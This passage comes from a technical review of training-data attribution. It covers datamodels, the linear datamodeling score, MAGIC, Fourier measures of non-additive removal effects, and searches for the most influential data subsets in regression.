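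With subsets of 10%, the error is in the opposite direction. Most of the data is missing, so each example is often the only one of its kind in the subset, and its weight reflects how useful it is without similar examples. Adding up the weights of ten similar examples therefore counts the same contribution several times.

Each weight thus averages an example's effect over the other examples that appear with it in subsets of one size. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for half-size subsets: without the penalty and with an unlimited number of trained networks, the weights are proportional to the difference between the average result with the example and the average result without it. Removing a coherent group from the full training set creates a combination of present and absent examples that may contribute almost nothing to that average.

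Ilyas and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a thought experiment about a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If every large subset contains many similar pictures, the margin barely varies and the regression gives none of those pictures much weight, although together they may matter a lot. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, which reveals its effect. For an unusual test image that depends on only a few training images, larger subsets work better because they let the regression identify those few.

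A simulation using linear regression on 125 points with 150 yes-or-no features supported this. Each group consisted of all the points with a given feature. Datamodels fitted on small subsets were better at predicting the effect of removing large groups, and those fitted on large subsets were better for small groups. The effect also appeared for one CIFAR-10 test image, where the 10% datamodel gave its highest weights to a set of near-duplicates in the training data that the 50% datamodel didn't identify.

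### Removing chosen images

The harder test is to remove chosen images from the full training set and retrain. Ilyas and colleagues did this for 300 random CIFAR-10 test images and 100 from FMoW. They removed sets ranging from 10 to 1,280 images, or 0.02% to 2.6% of CIFAR-10, and chose them in five ways:

- the images with the largest datamodel weights
- the images with the most negative weights
- the images with the highest influence scores
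- the images with the highest TracIn scores
- the images closest to the test image in a trained network's internal representation

They retrained 10 or 20 times without each set and compared the average change in margin with the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10, using the 50% datamodels, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman rank correlation was 0.98. On FMoW, using the 75% datamodels, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.94.

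The margin fell steadily as more of the highest-weight images were removed. This let Ilyas and colleagues estimate the smallest set whose removal makes networks misclassify a given test image on average. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images was enough (elsewhere the paper gives fewer than 200), and for a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. When they chose the images by the best of the other methods, they had to remove more than 600 to get a fifth of the test images misclassified.

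Ilyas and colleagues retrained after several removals and interpolated between the results to estimate how many training images must be removed to flip each prediction. Removing the estimated number flipped 67% of the predictions, and removing 20% more flipped 92%. They attribute the shortfall to noise in the retraining results, so it isn't evidence of interactions. A purely additive estimate, which counts how many of the largest weights it takes to exceed the image's average margin, correlated strongly with the estimate from retraining.

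The results are impressive for sets so unlike random subsets, but the test is less decisive than the correlations suggest. Like the correlations Koh and colleagues reported for logistic regression, these pool sets of very different sizes and don't show whether the predicted effects have the right magnitude. A search for the largest weights will also miss a redundant cluster if its members all have weights near zero. The sets chosen by internal representation are a partial check on this, since they contain similar images whatever their weights.

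Ilyas and colleagues also looked for cases where the predictions fail:

- With 2,560 to 10,240 images removed, up to 20% of the training set, the actual effects scattered more widely around the predictions, though the correlation remained high.
- For sets that influence functions or TracIn scored as most harmful to the prediction, the correlation was lower but still high. The effects of these removals were also much smaller.
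- Removing up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero weight had a negligible effect, as predicted. A random choice is unlikely to include the whole of any cluster, however.
- When they retrained a different network, ResNet-18, without the same sets, the predictions were somewhat less accurate.

Datamodels fitted at other fractions also correlated strongly with the actual effects, but each was better for some kinds of removal and worse for others.

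### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned the test on random subsets into a benchmark for any method that scores training examples. To compute its *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), researchers train a model on each of a set of random subsets of a fixed size and record its output on one test example. For each subset, they add up the scores that the method gives to the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the models' outputs, averaged over test examples.

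Suppose a method gives training examples a, b, c and d the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and training on four subsets gives the margins below.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| a and d | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| c and d | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The sums put the two middle subsets in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

Park and colleagues describe fitted datamodels as an "oracle" for this benchmark. Their weights are fitted to the same kind of data the benchmark uses, but fitting them accurately can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match the datamodels' LDS with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

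### Does the score favour additive methods?

Hu and colleagues object that the LDS assumes additivity, so a method may score higher only because it fits this flawed assumption more closely. Their linear regression results give the objection some support, because amplification and cancellation occur there even when every individual effect is exact. The benchmark remains common. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes a different attribution method, states the additive assumption explicitly but still uses the score.

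The predictions are additive, but the actual outputs come from retraining and include every interaction, so a method can't score well simply by assuming that effects add. Where interactions strongly affect the order of the outputs, they limit the score of every additive method. Park and colleagues justify the benchmark by arguing that good attribution scores should predict what happens when the training data changes. They also point out that the vast majority of attribution methods are already additive.

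The objection is stronger for methods that can predict joint effects. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of groups has a predicted value of 1/2, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because the predictions don't vary, even though the Shapley values are correct.

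In an experiment with eight groups, direct predictions from one of the non-linear surrogates had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results. Replacing these predictions with sums of the surrogate's Shapley values reduced the correlation to 0.386. Ranking the subsets by the method's direct predictions easily avoids this problem, and the definition of LDS in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) allows any predictor.

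Changing the predictor doesn't fix the other weakness, which is that the subsets are random. As the calculation for interchangeable examples showed, random subsets may almost never lack a whole redundant cluster, so a method could ignore the cluster's joint effect and still have an LDS close to 1. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times on each subset to average out random variation, which makes the comparison more precise but doesn't address this problem. *LoRIF* adds tests that remove groups chosen by their attribution scores. These targeted tests are more informative than a high LDS for anyone who wants to know what removing a particular data source would do.

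### MAGIC and the effect of removing more data

Training noise and errors in the scores usually make it hard to tell how much interactions lower an LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same training set always produces the same network. They eliminate the errors by calculating the influence function exactly for that training run.

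Give every training example a weight w_i that multiplies its loss throughout training, with 1 for an example that is present and 0 for one that is removed. The output f of the final network is then a function of all the weights. MAGIC finds its derivative at the point where every weight is 1 and estimates

removal effect of S ≈ −Σ_S ∂f/∂w_i.

To find the derivatives, the method works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the weights affected the final output through that update, then carries the derivative back to the previous step. Unlike the classic formula, the method works even if training hasn't reached a minimum, but training must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights change the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom often have to modify them or start from a partly trained model.

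When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. Its LDS was 0.97 for removals of instruction-tuning data with the language model Gemma-2B, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. Adding accurate scores therefore predicts the effects of small random removals well, so much of the poor performance of additive methods on neural networks comes from inaccurate scores and training noise.

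The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20%. They attribute this to the curvature of f as the example weights move away from 1. That curvature includes interactions between examples and any non-linear response to a single example's weight, so the error doesn't measure interactions alone.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured the decline more precisely in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They calculated exact MAGIC scores for 500 test cases per task and retrained 300 models for each fraction removed.

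| Task | Training examples | LDS with 1% removed | LDS with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short stories | 2,048 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Removing five times as much data made the additive prediction clearly worse on CIFAR-10 but made no practical difference in fine-tuning. This may be because fine-tuning starts from a fixed pretrained model and changes it less, but the tasks also differ in data, architecture and optimiser. The drop on CIFAR-10 is also relevant to the objection of Hu and colleagues. The scores are exact derivatives and still lose accuracy on the benchmark, so being additive doesn't guarantee a high LDS.

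MAGIC's LDS of 0.778 with 5% of the data missing measures something different from the datamodels' correlation of above 0.99 with half of it missing. The datamodel correlation pools many test images, while MAGIC's LDS is calculated separately for each one. Datamodel weights are a best fit to subsets of the size being predicted, whereas MAGIC extrapolates from the slope at the full training set. The datamodel result also uses outputs averaged over 100 networks instead of a single network's output, and such an average may vary more smoothly with the data.

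MAGIC is accurate, but it needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues developed approximations that estimate scores for many test examples from fewer passes. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, the best of these had an LDS of 0.454 when 1% of the training data was removed, half that of the exact scores.

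How well effects add can also depend on the stage of training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) studied a language model trained on web text and mathematics, and removed 1% of the training blocks from each of four windows of the run, with 48 different removals per window. For eight test queries, it compared the changes in loss with summed attribution scores. The median correlation was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window where the model began to answer correctly. The standard deviation of the effects fell by a factor of 44 between the first window and the last.

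### Datamodels across model sizes

Retraining large models takes so much compute that practitioners often calculate attribution scores on a small model and apply them to a larger one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this practice in *Small-to-Large Generalization* with image networks of many widths. They used TRAK to estimate linear datamodels for each width and measured how well the scores predicted the outputs of the widest network.

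On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 when the scores came from the largest network and at least 0.19 when they came from smaller ones, even those 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller than the large one. The scores therefore lose little accuracy when they come from a smaller network, but even the largest network's scores weren't very accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to the limits of current estimators and to randomness in training. An LDS of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence about how additive the true effects are, and a better estimator might be more sensitive to model size.

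They also compared language models of 40 to 760 million parameters, each trained on ten different data distributions, such as Wikipedia or text selected for a particular task. Across the ten distributions, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated strongly with those of the largest model, which used 175 times as much computation. On some tasks, this held even when the small model was no more accurate than guessing. The smallest model, which used 1/370 of the largest model's computation, was a poor guide on two of six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. These experiments replaced the whole training distribution and compared the results directly, without adding up any scores. A small model can therefore stand in for a large one when testing the effect of retraining without a whole data source. The result will include the interactions within that source as they occur in the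 small model.

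## Measuring the non-additive part with Fourier analysis

When a linear datamodel predicts badly, the cause may be interactions, too few training runs or the randomness of training. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure the effect of interactions separately. It uses Fourier analysis to split a training result into a part that a linear datamodel can represent and a part that no linear datamodel can, and shows how to estimate the size of the second part without fitting a datamodel.

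### The Fourier expansion of a training result

Suppose each training example enters the training set independently with probability p. Let f(S) be the target function after training on the random subset S, averaged over training noise. Ilyas and colleagues fit their datamodels using subsets of a fixed size instead, but the difference is small for a large training set.

The expansion used so far starts from an empty training set and adds a correction for each unit, pair and so on. The Fourier expansion starts from the average result over all random subsets. It represents each example i by a number x_i that depends on whether the example is in the subset:

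x_i = √((1 − p)/p) if example i is present, and −√(p/(1 − p)) if it is absent.

At p = 0.5 these values are simply +1 and −1. For any p, x_i has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. One can then write

f(S) = f̂(∅) + Σ f̂(i) x_i + Σ f̂(i,j) x_i x_j + …,

with one coefficient for every set of examples. *Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (2019) gives the expansion for general p. To find a coefficient, multiply f(S) by the matching product of x's and average over all random subsets.

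This form is useful because its products are uncorrelated, so multiplying any two different ones and averaging gives zero. The average of f² is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. The *weight* at degree k, written W_k, is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of k examples. W_0 is the square of the average of f, and the variance of f across random subsets is W_1 + W_2 + W_3 + ….

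### What the best linear datamodel misses

Since the products are uncorrelated, adjusting the constant and single terms of a linear datamodel can't make up for a missing pair or triple term. The linear datamodel with the lowest average squared error therefore keeps the constant and single terms of the Fourier expansion unchanged. Its error is the *residual weight* W_2 + W_3 + …, which more training runs can't reduce. To reduce it, a surrogate needs interaction terms, as the tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues have.

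For example, when p = 0.5, the four combinations of the redundant pair from the first accuracy table are equally likely, and the coefficients are as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Coefficient | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0.82 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.50)/4 | 0.73 | 0.5329 |
| a | (0.82 + 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.50)/4 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| b | (0.82 + 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.50)/4 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| a and b | (0.82 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50)/4 | −0.07 | 0.0049 |

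The variance is 0.0064 + 0.0064 + 0.0049 = 0.0177. The best linear datamodel leaves 0.0049 of it, or 28%, unexplained. It predicts 0.89 with both examples, 0.73 with either one alone and 0.57 with neither, and each of these four predictions is off by 0.07.

With only two examples, the pair coefficient is the interaction multiplied by p(1 − p), here −0.28 × 0.25. In a larger training set, the pair coefficient is p(1 − p) times the average interaction over random subsets of the other examples.

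The penalty that Ilyas and colleagues put on large weights adds another error. At p = 0.5, with unlimited training runs, a penalty of strength λ moves every weight towards zero by 2λ and sets any weight smaller than 2λ in magnitude to zero. Members of a large redundant cluster have tiny weights, so theirs are among the first to be set to zero as λ increases.

### Noise stability

A single experiment can estimate the residual weight, even though it is the sum of a huge number of coefficients. The experiment uses *noise stability*, which measures how similar a function's outputs remain when part of its input changes at random.

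Take a random training set and make a second one from it. Each example keeps its status, present or absent, with probability ρ. Otherwise, draw its status afresh. At ρ = 1 the two training sets are identical, and at ρ = 0 they are unrelated. Let h(ρ) be the average product of the two results. A term with k examples contributes to this average only if all k keep their status, because a fresh draw averages to zero. This happens with probability ρ^k, so

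h(ρ) = W_0 + W_1 ρ + W_2 ρ² + W_3 ρ³ + ….

If f is additive, h is a straight line, and any upward bend comes from interactions. Saunshi and colleagues use this to estimate the residual weight:

1. Choose several values of ρ between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, draw many pairs of overlapping training sets as described above.
3. Train a model on each set and record its output on the test example.
4. Multiply the two outputs in each pair and average the products to estimate h(ρ).
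5. Fit a low-degree polynomial in ρ to these estimates. Its constant and linear coefficients estimate W_0 and W_1.
6. Subtract both from h(1), which is the total weight. What remains is the residual weight.

For the redundant pair, h is 0.5329 at ρ = 0, 0.5405 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5506 at ρ = 1. A straight line between the first and last points would give 0.5418 at ρ = 0.5. The quadratic through all three points has coefficients 0.5329, 0.0128 and 0.0049, which are the weights in the table.

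Real data may have weight at many degrees, and a quadratic fit to widely spaced values of ρ can then misjudge W_1. Using small values of ρ helps, because ρ² and higher powers are close to zero there. But the slope then depends on a tiny difference between two averages, so estimating it takes more training runs.

Training noise doesn't bias the estimate if every model has its own random seed, because independent noise in the two models' outputs averages out of their product. This holds even at ρ = 1, where the two models share a training set. Squaring a single model's output instead would count the noise as residual weight.

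The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend directly on the size of the training set, because the method estimates a few averages instead of one weight per example. The same models can also be used for every test example. But a precise estimate can still require many runs. In the worked example, estimating the residual of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.001 would take nearly 600,000 pairs of runs at each of the three values of ρ. Most of the sampling error comes from the large constant, 0.73. Subtracting it from every result before multiplying leaves W_1 and W_2 unchanged and reduces the number of pairs to under 10,000.

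### Results on 1,000 test examples

Saunshi and colleagues estimated the residual weight for 1,000 test examples and divided each estimate by the total weight. Almost half of the examples had a normalised residual below 0.1. The linear fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary.

The first result measures the residual as a share of the total weight, which includes W_0, the squared average. W_0 gives no information about which training examples matter, so the result doesn't show that a linear datamodel explains at least 90% of the variation for almost half of the examples. For the redundant pair, dividing by the total weight instead of the variance reduces the residual from 28% to about 1%. Even a predictor that ignored the training data and always answered 0.73 would have a normalised error of only about 3%.

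Dividing by the total weight also makes the normalised residual smaller for confident examples. If models are reliably right about an image, their average output is large compared with its variation across training sets, so the normalised residual is small whether or not that variation is additive. This may explain part of the contrast with examples near the boundary. Dividing the residual by W_1 + W_2 + … instead would show how much of the variation is additive.

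The result also depends on the inclusion probability, as the redundant pair shows.

| Inclusion probability | Variance | Residual weight | Share of variance | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0140 | 0.0006 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.0177 | 0.0049 | 28% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 60% | 0.1% |

At 0.9, at least one of the two examples is nearly always present, so accuracy rarely changes. The linear datamodel has a tiny error but misses most of the little variation there is. The share of variance it misses is largest at 0.9, even though the effects look closest to additive there from the last column alone.

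### The average effect of removing a group

The Fourier coefficients also give the effect of removing a group G from a random training set. Removing it sets x_i to −r for every member, where r = √(p/(1 − p)). Averaged over random subsets, the result changes by

average group effect = −r Σ f̂(i) + r² Σ f̂(i,j) − r³ Σ f̂(i,j,k) + …,

where the sums run over the single examples, pairs, triples and so on inside G. The first term is the sum of the average single effects, and the others are the non-additive part. Some members may already be missing from the random subset, so these averages are usually smaller than the effects of removing examples that are certain to be there.

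For the redundant pair at p = 0.5, r is 1. Removing one example from a random subset lowers accuracy by 0.08 on average, and removing both lowers it by 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.23, from 0.73 to 0.50.

Saunshi and colleagues use this kind of analysis to study when group influences are additive. A small residual weight doesn't guarantee that they are, just as a good fit on random subsets didn't guarantee a good prediction for a redundant cluster. At p = 0.9, r is 3, so the formula multiplies a pair coefficient by 9 and a five-example coefficient by 243. A five-example coefficient of 0.001 therefore adds only a millionth to the residual weight but contributes 0.243 to the effect of removing those five examples.

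### A threshold example

To show how large the difference can be, Saunshi and colleagues consider a test example that the model classifies correctly exactly when more than half of a set A of training points is present. With an inclusion probability of 0.9 and five points removed, their lower bound implies that the group effect is at least 125 times the sum of the single effects.

This is because a random subset nearly always contains far more than half of A, so losing one more point rarely matters. In the rare subsets where the model fails, about half of A is missing. If A is large, a given point is therefore absent from about 50% of the failures but only 10% of all subsets. Removing that point thus makes failure about five times as likely, and removing five points makes it about 5⁵ = 3,125 times as likely. If q is the original probability of failure, removing each point alone adds 4q, so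 the five separate effects sum to 20q. Removing all five together adds 3,124q, which is about 156 times that sum.

The proof uses Stirling's approximation for factorials and assumes that the removed points are a small share of A. For small sets, the exact binomial probabilities give a lower ratio than the bound.

| Points in A | Sum of five single drops in accuracy | Drop when all five are removed | Ratio |
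|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0067 | 0.47 | 70 |
| 21 | 0.000029 | 0.0033 | 114 |
| 29 | 0.0000004 | 0.000052 | 126 |
| 101 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 148 |

Among odd-sized sets, the ratio first exceeds 125 at 29 points. At that size, removing all five lowers the probability of a correct answer by only about 0.00005, too little to detect with any realistic number of training runs. With 101 points, the group effect is effectively zero. The smallest case matters most in practice, and there the ratio is 70 and the group effect is 0.47.

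These figures also apply only to removal from random 90% subsets. If all 11 points are present, removing five doesn't change the prediction because the other six are still a majority, but removing a sixth makes it wrong.

### Margins and probabilities

The threshold example becomes exactly additive if the target function is the margin instead of the probability of a correct answer. The margin is the number of points of A that are present, minus half the size of A, and the model is right when the margin is positive. Removing a point of A lowers the margin by 1, whatever else is missing, so removing five points from the full set lowers it by 5. For removal from a random 90% subset, the average drop is 0.9 for one point and 4.5 for five. Every Fourier coefficient beyond the single terms is zero, so all the non-additivity in the accuracy comes from the rule that turns a margin into a right or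 wrong answer.

A smoother rule has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the margin is the log-odds of the correct label and equals 5, with five training examples contributing 1 each. Removing one example lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.993 to 0.982. Five such drops sum to 0.056, but removing all five examples lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.493. The group effect is nearly nine times the sum, although the examples don't interact in their effect on the margin.

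This may partly explain why the linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues predict margins so well, but they chose margins for other reasons. One was saturation. The trained networks were either always right or always wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, so a datamodel of correctness has nothing to fit on those images. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 200 networks on one random subset and checked whether the outputs on each test image followed a normal distribution, as the textbook model of linear regression assumes. Margins passed this check, while correctness, probability and loss nearly always failed it. The check concerns the noise between runs on the same training set, so it can't show that the effects of different training examples add up. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit.

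The threshold example assumes a margin that counts training points, so it doesn't explain why a real network's margin should be additive. The evidence for real networks comes from retraining. Ilyas and colleagues retrained after removing increasing numbers of the highest-weight training images for each of five CIFAR-10 test images, and the change in margin was roughly proportional to the predicted change.

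Switching to margins also can't remove interactions that arise during training. Predictions in linear regression never pass through a threshold or a probability, yet removing four copies of one point could have sixteen times the effect of removing one. For image networks, *ProxySPEX* found redundant and complementary groups in the margins of the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. It extracted the strongest interactions between pairs and among triples of training images for 60 test images. Its rule for telling redundant groups from complementary ones is only a heuristic. For one picture of a frog, it listed redundant bird images as complementary because of strong higher-order interactions. The search shows that interactions remain on the margin scale, but it did not measure what share of the variance they account for.

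## Searching for the set whose removal matters most

Removal effects that nearly add up for random groups can be far from additive for a few particular groups, and some analysts want to find those groups. Among all sets of at most k training examples, they look for the one whose removal changes the target function most. Hu and colleagues call this *most influential subset selection*. The rest of this section covers the search for the largest increase in the target. Finding the largest decrease is the same problem with the target's sign reversed.

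The search is a severe test of additive scores because it favours sets whose members amplify one another's effects. If two sets have the same sum of single effects, the search selects the one whose joint removal has the larger effect.

### Why economists ask

A study's sample always differs somewhat from the population a policy will affect, because some people refuse to answer, some records get lost, and the world changes between the study and the decision. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) therefore ask whether dropping a tiny part of the data would overturn a study's conclusion. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, removing one household changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample changes the sign of some estimated health effects.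 Other results they examined held up when they removed 5% or 10% of the data. They advise readers to treat a fragile result as less likely to carry over to other populations, not to discard it.

An estimate can have a small standard error and still be fragile in this way. Suppose the points' influence scores, each multiplied by the number of points N, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 points, the standard error is 10/√N = 0.1, so an estimated effect of 0.25 is statistically significant. The highest 1% of the scaled scores average about 26.7, so removing those points moves the estimate by about 0.27, enough to reverse its sign. With a million points, the standard error falls to 0.01, but removing 1% still moves the estimate by 0.27. Broderick and colleagues show that this fragility depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, a ratio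 that more data doesn't change.

Checking every set is infeasible. There are about a billion ways to choose 4 points from 400, and running the analysis for all of them would take 33 years at one second each.

### Summing scores and taking the top k

Broderick and colleagues avoid the enumeration by sorting the influence scores from a single fit and selecting the k largest, leaving out any that are negative. Their sum is the predicted effect of removing the corresponding examples. This search is *one-pass* because it fits the model only once.

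To estimate how many points must be removed to reverse a conclusion, one goes down the sorted list until the predicted change is large enough. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies this check to gene activity in single cells, to estimate how few cells one must drop to flip the sign of a result or erase its significance.

Refitting the model without the selected points gives their actual effect. The worst case must be at least as large, so if the refit reverses the conclusion, the result is fragile. If the conclusion holds, removing a different set might still reverse it.

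The one-pass search works well when many points each have a little influence, as in the example with normal scores. It works less well when a few points have high leverage. In linear regression, the leverage correction fixes the estimated effect of removing each point on its own, but the search still doesn't account for interactions between points.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to raise the prediction at t = 0.8 as much as possible by removing at most two points from the earlier five-point regression.

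| Point at x = | Influence score | Exact single effect | Further effect once x = 2 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.47 |
| −1 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.40 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.80 | – |

With or without the leverage correction, the one-pass search selects the two end points, the only points with positive scores. Removing both raises the prediction by 1.33, less than removing the right end point alone. The search misses the best pair, x = 1 and x = 2, whose removal raises the prediction by 3.93, because x = 1 has a negative score as long as x = 2 is present.

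### The failure theorems

Hu and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for almost any arrangement of inputs. In their setup, all the outcomes follow a linear relation exactly, except at two points. One of these has an error of ε and the other an error of pε. The target is the prediction at a weighted average of the two points' inputs, with weights in the ratio 1 to p. They then show that some value of p defeats each version of the one-pass search:

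- If the two points have different leverages, influence scores can pick the wrong single point.
- If there are c copies of each of the two points, and the leverages differ, even exact single effects can pick the wrong set of c points. The cause is amplification.
- If the two points have a nonzero cross-leverage, exact single effects can pick the wrong pair. The cause is cancellation, as in the five-point example.

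When every cross-leverage is zero, selecting by exact single effects always finds the best set. Hu and colleagues choose both the errors and the target to produce failure, so the theorems show that failure is possible but not that it is common. The target also matters in practice. If it is the training loss itself, its gradient at the fitted parameters is zero, so every point has an influence score of zero and the one-pass search cannot rank the points.

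### Removing one point, refitting and repeating

An obvious remedy is an *adaptive greedy* search, which removes the point with the highest score, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. In 2021, Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this method for finding influential sets. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's 1980 textbook had already suggested a similar stepwise procedure for outliers.

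In the five-point example, the adaptive search first removes x = 2. After refitting, x = 1 has the highest score, and removing it gives the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that in their setup the adaptive search finds the best pair despite cancellation if that pair includes the strongest single point. With exact effects, this is because the second step compares every pair that contains the point already removed.

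A greedy search starts by removing the point with the largest individual effect and can't put it back, so it misses the best set if that set doesn't contain the point. For example, a regression through the origin with seven points at (1, 1), one at (1, −3) and two at (2, −1) has a fitted slope of 0. Removing (1, −3) changes the slope most, to 0.20, so the greedy search removes it first. Removing a second point can then raise the slope to at most 0.45, while removing the two points at (2, −1) instead would raise it to 0.50.

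| Points removed | New slope |
|---|---|
| (1, −3) | 0.20 |
| One of the points at (2, −1) | 0.17 |
| (1, −3) and one of the points at (2, −1) | 0.45 |
| Both points at (2, −1) | 0.50 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The adaptive search first removes (1, −3), the best single point, and can then reach only 0.45 with two removals. The best pair is the two copies at (2, −1), each of which masks the other's effect. With three removals, the adaptive search again finds the best set, which includes (1, −3).

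### Why the usual guarantee doesn't apply

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if two conditions hold. Adding an item must never lower the value, and an item must add no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The second condition is called diminishing returns, or submodularity.

Group removal can break both conditions. In the five-point example, removing x = −2 after x = 2 lowers the prediction, and removing x = 1 has an effect of −0.40 on its own but +2.13 after x = 2 is gone. Redundancy generally works against the guarantee, because each further removal from a redundant group has a larger effect than the one before.

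Hu and colleagues examine the second-order approximation to linear regression, where diminishing returns would require the interaction term of every pair to be zero or negative. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that this holds is at most ½ raised to half the number of points, which is below 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 points. They conclude that the true effects are unlikely to have diminishing returns either, and that finding even a set guaranteed to be nearly the best is probably hard.

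Another way to search is to use the second-order approximation, which turns the problem into choosing a zero or one for each training example to maximise a quadratic expression. An optimiser can solve this problem approximately. Because the expression contains pair terms, this search can detect clusters that the adaptive method misses at its first step. Hu and colleagues describe this approach but don't test it.

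### Tests on concrete, waveforms and digits

Hu and colleagues compared one-pass and adaptive searches on three datasets, holding out 50 test examples from each. For each test example, they used each method to choose a set of training examples to remove, then retrained without that set and measured the actual effect.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Target function | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
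| Concrete (compressive strength) | Linear regression | 980 | Prediction | Under 20 seconds |
| Waveform (two classes of signal) | Logistic regression | 3,204 | Log-odds of the correct class | 2 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Network with 128 hidden units | 5,000 | Log-odds of the correct class | 28 hours |

On Concrete, both searches used exact single effects, so the comparison isolates the benefit of refitting. On the other two datasets, they used influence scores. For MNIST, Hu and colleagues averaged the scores and the outcomes over five networks to reduce training noise. Removing up to 50 images one at a time for each of the 50 test images would have required 12,500 retrainings. They instead removed five at a time, so the search ignored interactions among the five images in each batch. They also started each network from its previous parameters, which cut training from 30 passes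 over the data to 8.

The adaptive search had a larger average effect than the one-pass search on all three datasets at every set size, and it won on more of the test examples. On MNIST its advantage persisted across five random seeds, although the share of test images on which it won varied.

Hu and colleagues simulated a dataset of 1,000 points, with two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true relation. The two searches performed similarly when removing fewer than 50 points. Beyond 50, the adaptive search did clearly better because refitting had updated its scores to reflect the loss of the first cluster. None of these experiments measured how close the adaptive search came to the best possible set.

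### Failures that a rerun would expose

Huang and colleagues ask only whether a method detects that removing at most 1% of the data can change the sign of a regression coefficient. They use this less demanding criterion because an analyst who finds three points out of 10,000 whose removal reverses a conclusion has learned much the same thing as one who finds that removing two is enough.

They distinguish two ways to miss a sign change. In a *failure without rerun*, the method predicts that the sign will hold although removing some small set would flip it. The method may still have selected the right points but underestimated their joint effect. Refitting without those points then exposes the error. This would happen with the four high-leverage copies discussed earlier if the method ranked them highest.

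In a *failure with rerun*, the method selects the wrong points. The analyst removes them, refits, sees that the sign has not changed, and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The table shows which methods passed after a rerun. Besides the one-pass and adaptive searches, Huang and colleagues tested two methods that treat the search as an optimisation problem. NetApprox lets points have fractional weights. The other method uses the commercial solver Gurobi, which started from a fractional solution in these tests.

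| Data | Removal that flips the sign | One-pass, influence | One-pass, exact | Adaptive, influence | Adaptive, exact | NetApprox | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | Missed | Found | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Bulk with little spread in x | 10 of 1,010 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
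| Gene activity in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Ames house prices | 3 of 340 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | Found | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |

Rerunning the analysis didn't correct the one-pass searches in any of the cases they missed. With the distant cluster, for instance, they selected a mix of cluster points and ordinary points, leaving enough of the cluster to hold the slope in place.

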